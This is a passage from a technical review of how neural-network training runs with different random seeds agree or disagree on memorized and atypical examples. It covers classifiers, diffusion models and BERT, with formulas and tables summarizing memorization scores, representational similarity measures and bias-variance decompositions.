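Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, tested how well copying neighbors describes a single network's predictions. For each image, they took a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar features near the end of the network. In deep networks trained on true labels, the vote almost always matched the network's predictions for test images. In networks that had memorized random labels, the vote matched the predictions for training images but not for test images. Copying neighbors is therefore a better description of networks that generalize than of networks that only memorize. However, a network could still be copying its single nearest neighbor, which a vote among 30 wouldn't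 reveal.

### Diffusion models can memorize and still agree

Memorization doesn't always make runs disagree, and diffusion models are the clearest exception. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to training images. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. If this procedure adds no further randomness, the result depends only on the model and the starting noise, so we can compare two models by giving them the same starting noise.

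In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) forced diffusion models to memorize CIFAR-10 images. They measured reproducibility as the share of 10,000 starting noises from which two models generated nearly the same image, as judged by an automatic copy detector. When the training set was small for the models' capacity, the models generated only copies of training images, but two models usually generated the same copy from the same noise.

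The reason is that the training objective has a single best solution. For a noisy image $x$, a noise level $\sigma$ and training images $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the best possible guess at the clean image is, in its simplest form,

$$D(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\lVert x-y_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

This solution is an average of the training images that gives more weight to those closer to the noisy image. As the noise decreases, almost all the weight goes to the closest one. The solution is thus a version of the nearest-image rule that classifiers don't follow, and all runs measure similarity by pixel distance. The seed doesn't appear in the formula, so all runs that reach this solution will generate the same images from the same noise. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) notes that such an optimal model can generate only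 its training images. On small training sets, Zhang and colleagues' models came close to this solution.

In diffusion training, noise can turn a training image into any other image, so the objective determines the best output for every possible input. Classifiers have no such unique solution, because their training error doesn't constrain their outputs for images outside the training set.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. With up to 100 faces each, the two models memorized their training images and generated different faces from the same noise. With 100,000 each, they generated nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these faces no longer resembled their training images. *Diffusion models under low-noise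 regime* (2025) reports the same transition with another type of diffusion model.

The two results are compatible because Kadkhodaie and colleagues changed the training data, so their small models memorized different faces and disagreed. The models that Zhang and colleagues compared were trained on the same data, and they agreed even though they differed in more than their seeds. So a diffusion model that memorizes depends heavily on its training set, but may hardly depend on its seed. Agreement between Zhang and colleagues' models was lower for training sets of intermediate size and rose again with more data, when the models began to generate new images. At that stage, seven quite different models trained on CIFAR-10 matched each other on at least 70% of starting noises. Two older types of image generator showed no such consistency.

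Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, attribute much of the agreement between models trained on separate data to simple statistics that the datasets share. Large random samples of photographs have nearly the same average image and pixel correlations. A linear model that uses only these statistics generates images similar to those of full diffusion models. When Wang and colleagues split the data so that the statistics differed, the models agreed much less.

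The linear theory also predicts that, in any given direction away from the average image, the variance between models grows with the square of the distance. Models should therefore disagree most on inputs that are atypical in this sense, though the theory describes the effect of different training data, not different seeds.

### Diffusion models memorize typical images first

In classifiers, the examples with high memorization scores are mostly atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in diffusion models. They first trained models on 20,000 artificial strings from a grammar in which some rules were more common than others. They counted a string as memorized once it appeared among 100,000 strings that a model generated at some point in training. On average, strings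 made from common parts appeared earlier than strings made from rare ones. Repetition can't explain this, because every training string was unique. Luck can't explain much of it either, because the grammar allows more than 6 billion strings.

They found the same order with 10,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Each photograph had labels for 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", and they used these labels to estimate how common its combination of features was. Photographs with common combinations appeared earlier among the generated images. By the end of training, 29.2% of the generated images were copies. Before copying became frequent, the models went through a phase of generating common features too often.

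This contradicts the idea that memorized examples are always atypical, but the two kinds of model also have to memorize different things. A classifier can infer the label of a typical dog from other dogs, so the dog's memorization score is near 0. A diffusion model can't reproduce a particular face from other faces, however typical it is, without storing details of that face. The same photograph could therefore have a low memorization score in a classifier and be among the first a diffusion model copies.

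The way Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured memorization may also favor typical images. A model that generates common features too often has more chances to copy a common training image, while its memorization of a rare image may go undetected for longer. They didn't examine whether runs with different seeds agree more on the images they memorize early.

### From random labels to a few odd examples

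Most examples in real datasets are regular, and they can determine what runs predict for an odd example that is held out. This can make runs disagree much less. When all labels are random, networks that haven't trained on an image match its recorded label only 10% of the time, and its memorization score and disagreement rate are both 0.9. The hypothetical mislabeled cat has a similar memorization score but a disagreement rate of only about 0.1, because the other cats lead nearly every run to the same answer.

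The results on random labels therefore apply best when the rest of the data provide little information about an example's class, such as when a rare object resembles several classes equally. They apply poorly to clear pictures with wrong labels.

Experiments with partly random data fit this distinction. Gu and Tresp found that networks gradually became less similar to each other as the share of random labels increased. Arpit and colleagues randomized 20% to 80% of the labels, and their networks were most accurate on new images before they had fitted the random labels. The networks apparently learned the general pattern first, then lost accuracy as they memorized the exceptions.

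Memorizing exceptions doesn't always do such harm. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with a fifth of the examples given random labels. At the two larger sizes tested, the deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted all the random labels. A network can therefore memorize some odd labels without losing the general solution, though neither experiment measured whether memorization changed how much runs agreed.

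The random seed can affect how strongly a network memorizes a single odd example. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) describes small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with one such example, called a canary, in the training set. Across 100 canaries, each tested with five seeds, the same canary could have a positive memorization score in one run and a negative score in another. The scores varied far more between runs than measurement noise could explain.

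Networks may also disagree about new images close to a memorized exception, since the region given the exception's label may be larger in some runs than in others. Arpit and colleagues found indirect support for this. When the training data were noisier, an imperceptible change could alter the network's answer on more of the validation images. Neither Gu and Tresp nor Attri and Guth measured disagreement near individual memorized examples, and Attri and Guth leave open whether their findings extend to naturally occurring memorization.

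## Whether internal representations of rare examples differ between runs

Two runs may label the same photograph "dog" for different reasons, one responding to the animal's fur and the other to the grass behind it. Researchers can't detect this difference from the predicted labels, least of all on memorized training images, where runs that fit every training label always agree. They therefore compare the activations (neuron outputs) that an image produces in each network.

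### Comparing activations from different runs

Comparing activations neuron by neuron doesn't work, because neurons have no fixed order. The twelfth neuron in a layer may respond to fur in one run and to wheels in another.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of neurons instead. It finds a weighted sum in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across images, then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, turn the correlations $\rho_i$ into a distance between two layers:

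$$\text{distance} = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i .$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for sums that account for more of the layer's activity.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares pairs of images. Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in one network, calculated as the dot product of their activations after subtracting the average activations, and let $L_{ij}$ be their similarity in the other network. Then

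$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} .$$

The result is 1 if both networks represent the same images as similar, to the same relative degree, and close to 0 if the similarities in one are unrelated to those in the other.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, tested these measures on ten small networks that differed only in their initial weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time. The weighted version of CCA did so 11.1% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among about ten layers.

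Whether two runs look alike can therefore depend on the measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compares BERT language models that differ only in their seeds. By weighted CCA, the models' representations are quite dissimilar, and changing the seed can alter them more than moving several layers up or down. CKA matches the layers better, but it mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues found that two runs of their CIFAR-10 networks shared only about 10 of 64 dimensions in the second-to-last layer, the same as the number of classes. Two runs can thus get a high CKA score because they separate the classes in the same way, even if they differ in finer details.

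### What an average can hide

An overall similarity of 0.925 could mean that every image scores 0.925, or that 93% of images score 0.95 and the remaining 7% score 0.6. If rare examples are in that 7%, readers can't tell from the overall score.

A few images can also distort CKA in the other direction. If two images have activations 20 times as large as usual, their similarity is 400 times that of an ordinary pair at the same angle, so the pair adds 160,000 times as much to the sum of squares in the denominator. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Davari and colleagues showed that shifting a subset of points changes CKA, and that the score can be manipulated without changing what the network does.

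Some newer measures are designed to resist such outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes a test in which 98% of the points stay the same, the rest move, and a reliable measure should stay close to 1. That is sensible for comparing whole networks, but a measure that passes this test hardly changes when the other 2% move, and those may be the examples of interest here.

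### Networks that fit the same random labels

Morcos and colleagues compared five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five trained with the same set of random labels.

Two groups of networks, one trained on true labels and the other on random labels, were compared on training images, where all networks within a group gave nearly identical outputs. In the early layers, both groups were equally consistent, probably because networks need to detect edges and similar features whatever the labels are. In later layers, the networks trained on random labels differed much more from each other than those trained on true labels did. They differed as much from each other as from the networks trained on true labels.

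This is direct evidence that runs can agree on memorized labels while representing the images differently. Weighted CCA is weak at matching layers, but here it compared the same layer in both groups, so the contrast is still informative. The later layers of the networks with true labels also differed from each other, with distances well above zero.

The result for random labels may not carry over to the few memorized images in an ordinary dataset. As with predictions, the many regular images may largely determine how a network represents an odd one.

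### Images that dominate large networks

In some large networks, a small group of images accounts for most of the variation in activations. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) call these images dominant datapoints in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*. They were investigating why very deep or wide networks often contain long blocks of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations. Most of the variation within such a block lies along one direction that its layers share. Most test images lie near the middle along this direction, but some lie orders of magnitude further out than the median image.

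The dominant images vary with the seed. They had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and white backgrounds in another trained with a different seed. Plain blue images strongly activated only the first network, and plain white images only the second. When Nguyen and colleagues recalculated CKA without the 10% most dominant images, the blocks disappeared in all three runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

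These images show how a minority of examples can make two runs' representations look very different. But they aren't atypical in the sense used here, because they share a simple pattern that is common in the dataset, such as a background color or, in medical scans, large dark spots. Nguyen and colleagues don't connect these images with memorization or with disagreement about labels.

Dominant images don't seem necessary for good performance either. Penalizing layers in which a single direction accounted for more than 20% of the variation removed the blocks without lowering accuracy, and made different runs more alike. Dominant images appear in networks that are large relative to their training set, so a network without them on CIFAR-10 may have them on a smaller dataset.

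### Measuring similarity one image at a time

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, proposed a version of CKA for individual images. For image $i$, it compares the image's similarities to all other images in one network with the same similarities in the other:

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_j K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j L_{ij}^2}} .$$

An image gets a high score if its neighbors are largely the same in both networks.

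Researchers trained pairs of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different initial weights and compared their second-to-last layers on the 10,000 test images. The overall similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.925. The similarity scores for individual images had the same average, but about 710 images scored below 0.85. The networks tended to label low-scoring images differently and were more likely to misclassify them.

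The result about misclassification adds less than it seems to, because Kolling and colleagues counted an image as correctly classified only if all six networks got it right. Every contested image therefore counts as misclassified. The comparison doesn't separate contested images from ones that all six networks get wrong in the same way, such as the mislabeled cat. Images that all six get wrong in the same way might well have very similar representations across networks.

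The link with predictions also arises partly because the second-to-last layer is so close to the output. Suppose this layer arranges the ten classes in tight, equally spaced clusters. An image that both runs place among the cats scores 1. If one run places it among the cats and the other among the dogs, it scores −0.11. If one places it among the cats and the other halfway between cats and dogs, it scores 0.67. Real networks are less regular, but low scores in this layer may still largely reflect disagreement about the label. Earlier layers would give more independent evidence, but the study looked only at the second-to-last one.

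Kolling and colleagues also altered 10% of the test images, and these scored lower than the rest. They designed one kind of alteration to fool one of the two networks, so a difference between the networks is unsurprising in that case. The results for blurred and warped images are more informative because those changes didn't target either network. They suggest that runs represent unfamiliar images less consistently, although blurring can also make an image ambiguous.

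Two networks can represent an image similarly and still make different predictions about it. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared ImageNet networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Images on which two networks disagreed had more similar representations than images on which they agreed, according to CKA and other measures of overall similarity. The images they disagreed on scored slightly lower only on a measure based on each image's ten nearest neighbors. The differences in predictions came from the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the networks agree more.

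These networks differed in more than their seeds, so the result doesn't directly contradict Kolling and colleagues. It does show that two networks can label an image differently even when they represent it similarly. If the image lies close to the boundary between two classes, a slight difference in the boundary's position is enough to change the label.

The most recent per-image work compares different models rather than repeated runs. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, took three large image models with different training methods and found each image's 50 nearest neighbors in each model. They then trained a small network to predict how many of these neighbors the models would share, using only one model's representation of the image. The predictions correlated with the true overlap at 0.71 to 0.75, and at 0.70 to 0.77 for other combinations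 of models. How similarly models represent an image therefore depends partly on the image, and can be estimated from one model's activations. Prediction depth can similarly be used to estimate agreement about labels. Because the models had different training data and objectives, the result doesn't show how much the seed contributes to differences in representation.

### Where networks store memorized examples

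If a network memorizes an odd image, some of its weights must hold the necessary information. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) looked for these weights in networks trained on data with 10% random labels.

Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time of a trained nine-layer ResNet to its initial weights and retrained it using only the correctly labeled images, with all other layers frozen. If the network again gave the mislabeled images their wrong labels, the other layers must have stored enough information to produce those labels. This happened for most layers, including the last few. On CIFAR-10, layers 4 and 5 were the exceptions. For atypical images with correct labels, chosen by a C-score below 0.5, there were no exceptions. They conclude that networks spread the memorization of atypical images across more layers than that of mislabeled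 ones.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence that most layers are unnecessary. When retraining fails to restore the wrong labels, the layer may have been essential, or retraining may have reached a different solution, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge. The test is also easier to pass for atypical images, because a layer retrained on typical images can infer some of their correct labels but can't infer random labels.

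Maini and colleagues got a clearer result by testing individual neurons. They switched off the most important neurons for an image one at a time until the network changed its answer. This took about 5 neurons on average for mislabeled images and 16 for correctly labeled ones. In convolutional layers, they counted each channel as one neuron. The important neurons were scattered over several layers, which were similar for both kinds of image.

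Maini and colleagues averaged their layer experiments over three seeds and didn't compare where individual runs stored the same image. Another of their experiments suggests the location could easily vary. They assigned each training image its own small set of neurons, which were active only when the network trained on that image. Switching off all these neurons after training lowered accuracy on the mislabeled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%, but only from 99.9% to 90.8% on the correctly labeled ones. Many of the correctly labeled images the network then got wrong were ambiguous or unusual. Since the researchers could choose where the network stored its exceptions, the images alone don't determine the location. The seed might influence it in ordinary training, but these experiments didn't test that, so this remains a guess.

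Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, found similar evidence in 20 language models from six families, again without comparing seeds. They disabled attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and checked whether the models could still reproduce memorized passages. The heads that were important for this were spread over the layers similarly within each family but differently across families. Memorized passages were also more sensitive than other text to noise in the activations, which fits the finding that mislabeled images depend on few neurons.

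Per-example comparisons of activations between language models that differ only in their seeds are hard to find. Other recent work varies the seed but makes different measurements. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares output probabilities and finds that, on infrequent words and word fragments, models end up less alike than they were at the start of training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tracks which features reappear when a sparse autoencoder is retrained, so the seed that changes is the autoencoder's, not the language model's.

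### Convergence on average

Larger networks often have more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues both found this when they widened networks trained on CIFAR-10. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they have different designs or one learns from text and another from images.

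The evidence depends on how one measures similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the original study found only a very weak trend with CKA, and argues that similarity depends on the inputs used for the comparison as well as on the models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend between language and vision models continues in newer models if the image captions are clean and informative, and notes that a model's depth and width can affect similarity scores.

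Average similarity between runs could rise clearly with network size even if runs kept differing on a minority of examples. In the earlier illustration, 93% of images scored 0.95 and 7% scored 0.6. If the majority rises to 0.98 and the minority doesn't change, the average rises from 0.925 to 0.953. Kolling and colleagues found such an uneven distribution but didn't vary network size, and the studies that did vary it reported averages. So it is not yet known whether the minority of examples with differing representations shrinks as networks grow.

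## Classifiers of increasing size, each trained many times

Testing whether training runs of larger networks disagree on fewer examples requires many runs at each size. With one run per size, a changed prediction could come from the new size or the new seed. Most experiments with repeated runs at each size date from 2021 to 2023 and use networks that are small by current standards.

### Average memorization rises, then falls

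Lukasik and colleagues estimated memorization scores for image classifiers of many sizes. For each size they trained 400 networks on random 70% subsets of the training data, so each image was left out for about 120 of them. On CIFAR-100 they used ResNets with 8, 14, 20, 32, 44, 56 and 110 layers. They also ran tests on CIFAR-10, on a reduced version of ImageNet, and on the full ImageNet. For the full ImageNet they used MobileNets (compact convolutional networks) of five widths.

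On CIFAR-100 the average score rose up to ResNet-20 and then fell slightly. The score is the difference between accuracy on training images and accuracy on held-out images, both of which improve with depth. Small networks can't fit all their training labels, so at first training accuracy has more room to improve and the difference widens. Once training accuracy reaches about 100%, only held-out accuracy can still improve, and the difference shrinks. On ImageNet the networks never fitted all their training labels, and the average score was still rising at the largest size.

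The position of the peak depends on how much data the networks have to fit. In a separate list of CIFAR-100 results, the gap between training and test accuracy is 23 percentage points for ResNet-20, 29 for ResNet-32 through ResNet-56, and 27 for ResNet-110. This later peak makes sense if the list describes training on the full dataset, which is harder to fit than a 70% subset.

The average score changed little, but in deeper networks more images had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1. Lukasik and colleagues found this on all four datasets, and also when they made a 32-layer ResNet wider instead of deeper. One would expect more scores near 0 from networks that generalize better, but the increase near 1 is more surprising. If a network already fits an image's label, a rising score means that larger networks are less likely to predict that label when they haven't trained on the image.

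Learning speed and prediction depth take less compute than the memorization score and correlate well with it at a fixed network size, but their distributions don't split into two groups as networks grow. A study that uses them instead could therefore miss the images that larger networks memorize more.

### Which images larger networks memorize more

Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 training images by how their scores changed from ResNet-8 to ResNet-110. A "cap-shaped" score rises and then falls. They counted the images twice, once ignoring changes below 0.05 and once ignoring changes below 0.10.

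| Change in score with depth | Ignoring changes below 0.05 | Ignoring changes below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Increasing | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Decreasing | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Cap-shaped | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

Lukasik and colleagues write in the abstracts of both their 2023 preprint and the 2024 journal version that most examples become less memorized in larger models, but the preprint's counts don't support this. More images have increasing scores than decreasing ones at either threshold. Even with the cap-shaped images added, the decreasing ones make up 46% of the dataset at one threshold and 29% at the other.

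The second column of percentages is probably more reliable. With 120 held-out runs, an accuracy of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.046. The difference in accuracy between two classifier sizes then has a standard error of about 0.065, so a change of 0.05 can easily be noise.

The increasing group also mixes two kinds of change. ResNet-8 fits only 66% of its training labels, so it might still classify the mislabeled cat as "cat" after training on it as "dog", which gives a memorization score near 0. ResNet-110 predicts "dog" if it trains on the image and "cat" if it doesn't, so its score is near 1. The score rises even though both networks predict "cat" when the image is held out. Decreases may well dominate among networks deeper than ResNet-20, where the average score falls, but the counts don't separate those sizes from the smaller ones.

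Lukasik and colleagues looked at the images and judged those in the constant group to be mostly easy and unambiguous. Images with decreasing or cap-shaped scores tend to be difficult but correctly labeled. Those with increasing scores are often mislabeled or show two things from different classes in the dataset, such as a bee on a sunflower.

They illustrate the decreasing scores with an artificial dataset of points in a plane. One class forms a ring, and the other forms a larger ring around it plus a few outliers in the middle. They left out one outlier and trained networks with several seeds. A network with one hidden layer drew separate regions around the remaining outliers, and the missing one tended to fall outside them. A network with four hidden layers drew a single region around the outliers that also covered the missing one. It could therefore classify that point correctly without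 training on it, which lowers the memorization score. This toy example suggests how a larger network can treat a few isolated exceptions as a pattern.

For ambiguous images, they suggest that one possible label may be easier to learn than the other, so that small networks favor the easy label and larger ones shift toward the hard one. As networks grow, the memorization score then rises if the dataset uses the easy label and falls if it uses the hard one.

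Distillation mostly affects the increasing group. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Lukasik and colleagues distilled a ResNet-110 into a ResNet-32. Of the images that the student memorized less than an ordinary ResNet-32 did, 97.2% came from the increasing group. The student fitted fewer training labels than the ordinary ResNet-32 (95% instead of 98%) but was more accurate on test images (73% instead of 69%).

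### From memorization scores to disagreement

Lukasik and colleagues didn't measure disagreement between runs, but we can work out part of it from their scores. If networks fit every label they train on, two held-out runs differ in correctness on an image with probability $2m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the image's memorization score. They differ half of the time at a score of 0.5, but only 18% of the time at a score of 0.1 or 0.9. Averaged over all images, with $\bar m$ for the average score, this becomes

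$$\mathbb{E}\left[2m(1-m)\right] = 2\bar m(1-\bar m) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(m).$$

Disagreement about correctness therefore falls when the average score moves away from 0.5 or when the scores spread out. Once the CIFAR-100 networks fitted their labels, the average score, already below 0.5, fell further, and more images' scores moved to the extremes. Runs of the deeper networks should then differ in correctness less often, even though those networks memorize some images more.

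Average memorization can also rise while disagreement falls. Suppose a small network has a score of 0.5 on each of 100 images. Two of its runs then differ in correctness on 50 images on average. If a larger network has a score of 0.1 on 40 of the images and 0.9 on the other 60, its average score is higher (0.58), but two of its runs differ on only 18 images on average.

This calculation works only for networks that fit their training labels, which on CIFAR-100 means ResNet-44 and deeper, or ResNet-32 as an approximation. It can be badly wrong for smaller networks. If a network gets an image right 60% of the time after training on it and 50% of the time otherwise, the image's score is only 0.1, but two runs trained without it differ half of the time. The runs also trained on different subsets, so the disagreement isn't due to the seed alone.

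A larger problem is that two runs can both be wrong and still give different answers. Lukasik and colleagues list the three most likely predictions for some of the images. If we read these figures as shares of held-out runs, we can estimate the full disagreement rate. ResNet-110 predicts "road" 100% of the time for an image with the recorded label "forest". For an image with the label "bee", it predicts "mouse" 44% of the time, "squirrel" 27% and "rabbit" 8%. Both images have memorization scores above 0.9, but the estimated disagreement rate is 0 for the "forest" image and about 0.7 for the "bee" image.

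The next table gives the same estimate for some of the images whose scores changed most between ResNet-20 and ResNet-110. Models of both sizes fit these images when trained on them. The disagreement rates are slight overestimates because the calculation counts all unlisted predictions as different from each other.

| Recorded label | Held-out predictions, ResNet-20 | Held-out predictions, ResNet-110 | Memorization score | Disagreement rate |
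|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 36% squirrel, 27% snail, 21% seal | 91% squirrel, 6% snail, 3% seal | 0.64 → 0.09 | 0.75 → 0.17 |
| Lion | 36% lion, 16% camel, 9% skyscraper | 94% lion, 2% skyscraper, 1% hamster | 0.64 → 0.06 | 0.84 → 0.12 |
| Telephone | 50% telephone, 40% television, 6% keyboard | 88% television, 9% telephone, 3% keyboard | 0.50 → 0.91 | 0.59 → 0.22 |
| Willow tree | 74% willow tree, 21% forest, 3% palm tree | 75% forest, 20% willow tree, 2% oak tree | 0.26 → 0.80 | 0.41 → 0.40 |
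| Shark | 78% shark, 15% dolphin, 5% whale | 40% shark, 32% dolphin, 21% whale | 0.22 → 0.60 | 0.37 → 0.69 |

The squirrel and the lion are difficult images that the larger network has learned to recognize, so memorization and disagreement both fall. Memorization rises for the other three images, but disagreement falls for the telephone, stays the same for the willow tree and nearly doubles for the shark. For the willow tree, most ResNet-20 runs prefer one reasonable label and most ResNet-110 runs prefer another, but the runs disagree with each other about as much at both sizes.

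### Disagreement relative to error

Larger networks usually make fewer errors, which leaves fewer examples on which their runs can disagree. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the average disagreement rate by the average error rate. This ratio is 1 for a calibrated ensemble. A lower ratio means that the runs share more of their errors than they would if the ensemble were calibrated.

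The tests covered image classifiers, fine-tuned language models and simpler methods. As networks gained enough capacity to fit all their training labels, the ratio went from above 1 to below 1, sometimes abruptly, so disagreement fell more than the drop in error would explain. Ensembles of decision trees were an exception.

The ratio also limits how much a majority vote can help. For tasks with two classes, and under a mild condition that rules out ensembles whose majority is wrong unusually often, Theisen and colleagues prove that

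$$\text{ratio} - 1 \;\le\; \text{share of errors that voting removes} \;\le\; \text{ratio}.$$

If the ratio is 0.5, for instance, voting can remove at most half of the errors. The runs share the rest.

The growing group of CIFAR-100 images with scores near 1 is consistent with this result. When nearly all held-out runs miss the recorded label, they often predict the same alternative, such as "television" for the telephone. These images raise the error rate but add little disagreement between runs.

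### BERT models become more accurate but hardly more consistent

Zhong and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how the effect of seeds varies with model size, using five sizes of BERT. The smallest, mini, has 4 layers, and the largest has 24 layers, each four times as wide. BERT first trains on a large body of general text (pretraining), then on labeled examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). At each size, they pretrained ten models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gives 50 models per task.

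Their main task was MNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If $a$ is the instance accuracy, and $a_P$ the accuracy among the runs that share the pretraining seed $P$, the error on one instance splits into three parts:

$$1-a \;=\; \underbrace{(1-a)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_P(a_P)}_{\text{pretraining variance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\left[a_P(1-a_P)\right]}_{\text{fine-tuning variance}} .$$

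The squared bias is the probability that two independent runs are both wrong. The sum of the two variances is the probability that the first is wrong and the second right. Dividing that sum by the error gives the seed's share of the error, which is the chance that a second run will be right when the first is wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the averages Zhong and colleagues report.

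| Size | Squared bias | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Total error | Seed's share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.256 | 21% |
| Small | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.232 | 23% |
| Medium | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.211 | 26% |
| Base | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.187 | 28% |
| Large | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.161 | 31% |

From mini to large, the error fell by more than a third, but the variance due to the seeds fell only from 0.053 to 0.050. Nearly all the improvement came from a drop in errors that the runs shared, so the seed's share of the error rose even though the runs were about as consistent as before.

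How size affects consistency depends on which seed changes. When both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds differed, two mini models gave different results on 10.7% of instances, compared with 10.1% for two large models. When only the fine-tuning seed differed, the rate was 7.2% for mini models and 8.6% for large ones. Someone who repeatedly fine-tunes the same pretrained BERT will therefore see slightly more disagreement with the large version. Zhong and colleagues describe these rates as differences in predictions, but the rates are almost exactly twice the variances in the table, so they seem to count only differences in correctness.

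A more accurate model's predictions can vary less between runs, so Zhong and colleagues also compared model sizes on instances with similar bias. On MNLI, the larger models still had less pretraining variance. Across their three tasks and two error measures, fine-tuning variance generally grew with model size and was two to eight times as large as pretraining variance. The large models also had less pretraining variance than the base models, but the order of the other sizes was inconsistent.

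These results don't fit the prediction for calibrated ensembles, that disagreement falls exactly as fast as error. The mini models can't be a calibrated ensemble. MNLI has three classes, so two runs that are both wrong can choose different wrong answers at most half of the time. Even at that limit, the mini models' full disagreement rate would be about 21%, well below their 26% error rate. For the large models, the maximum is just under 16%, close to their 16% error rate. The large models could therefore be closer to calibration, but only if their wrong answers divide almost evenly between the two wrong classes.

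*Model Agreement via Anchoring* gives a bound on disagreement that is tight only where doubling a network's size would hardly reduce its error. BERT's error was still falling by two to three percentage points from each size to the next, so the bound doesn't guarantee a drop in disagreement here either.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that as more recent language models grew larger, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones. However, they sampled repeated answers from the same model instead of retraining it.

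### Examples on which larger models do worse

A larger BERT is more accurate overall than a smaller one but does worse on some instances. Comparing one model of each size would exaggerate the number of these instances, because models of the same size also disagree with each other. A single large model was wrong on 4.5% of the instances that a base model got right, but two base models with different fine-tuning seeds differed on about 8%.

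Zhong and colleagues therefore compared instance accuracies, and estimated how often chance would make a larger model look worse. They formed two groups, each with five mini models and five large ones, so any difference in accuracy between the groups must be due to chance. They then took the share of instances on which the large models did much worse than the mini models, and subtracted the share on which the two mixed groups differed by a large amount. On average, the result can't exceed the true share of instances on which the large models are worse.

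In this test, each pretrained model's prediction combines those of its five fine-tuned versions. On 4.22% of MNLI instances, the large models' accuracy was at least 0.4 lower than the mini models'. A drop that large occurred in only 0.35% of the chance comparisons. The large models are therefore worse on at least 3.9% of instances, although their overall accuracy is about 10 points higher. On 0.48% of instances, all ten mini models were right and all ten large models were wrong.

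The recorded labels explain some of these cases. For each of three tasks, the first author checked 100 instances without knowing which of two groups each came from. In one group, the large models' accuracy was at least 0.9 lower than the mini models'. The other was a sample of the remaining instances. In the table below, SST-2 asks whether a text is positive or negative, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing. The percentages in parentheses are for the remaining instances.

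| Recorded label | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66% (86%) | 55% (88%) | 60% (87%) |
| Debatable but reasonable | 17% (5%) | 8% (4%) | 26% (10%) |
| Wrong | 9% (5%) | 10% (0%) | 10% (1%) |
| Annotator unsure | 5% (1%) | 25% (6%) | 2% (0%) |

Wrong and debatable labels were more common where the large models did worse, as they were among the CIFAR-100 images whose memorization scores increased with model size. In both cases, larger models were less likely to give the recorded label to an example they hadn't trained on, and sometimes that label was wrong. But more than half of the labels were correct in every task, so the large models do get some instances wrong that the mini models get right. Zhong and colleagues found no obvious pattern in those instances.

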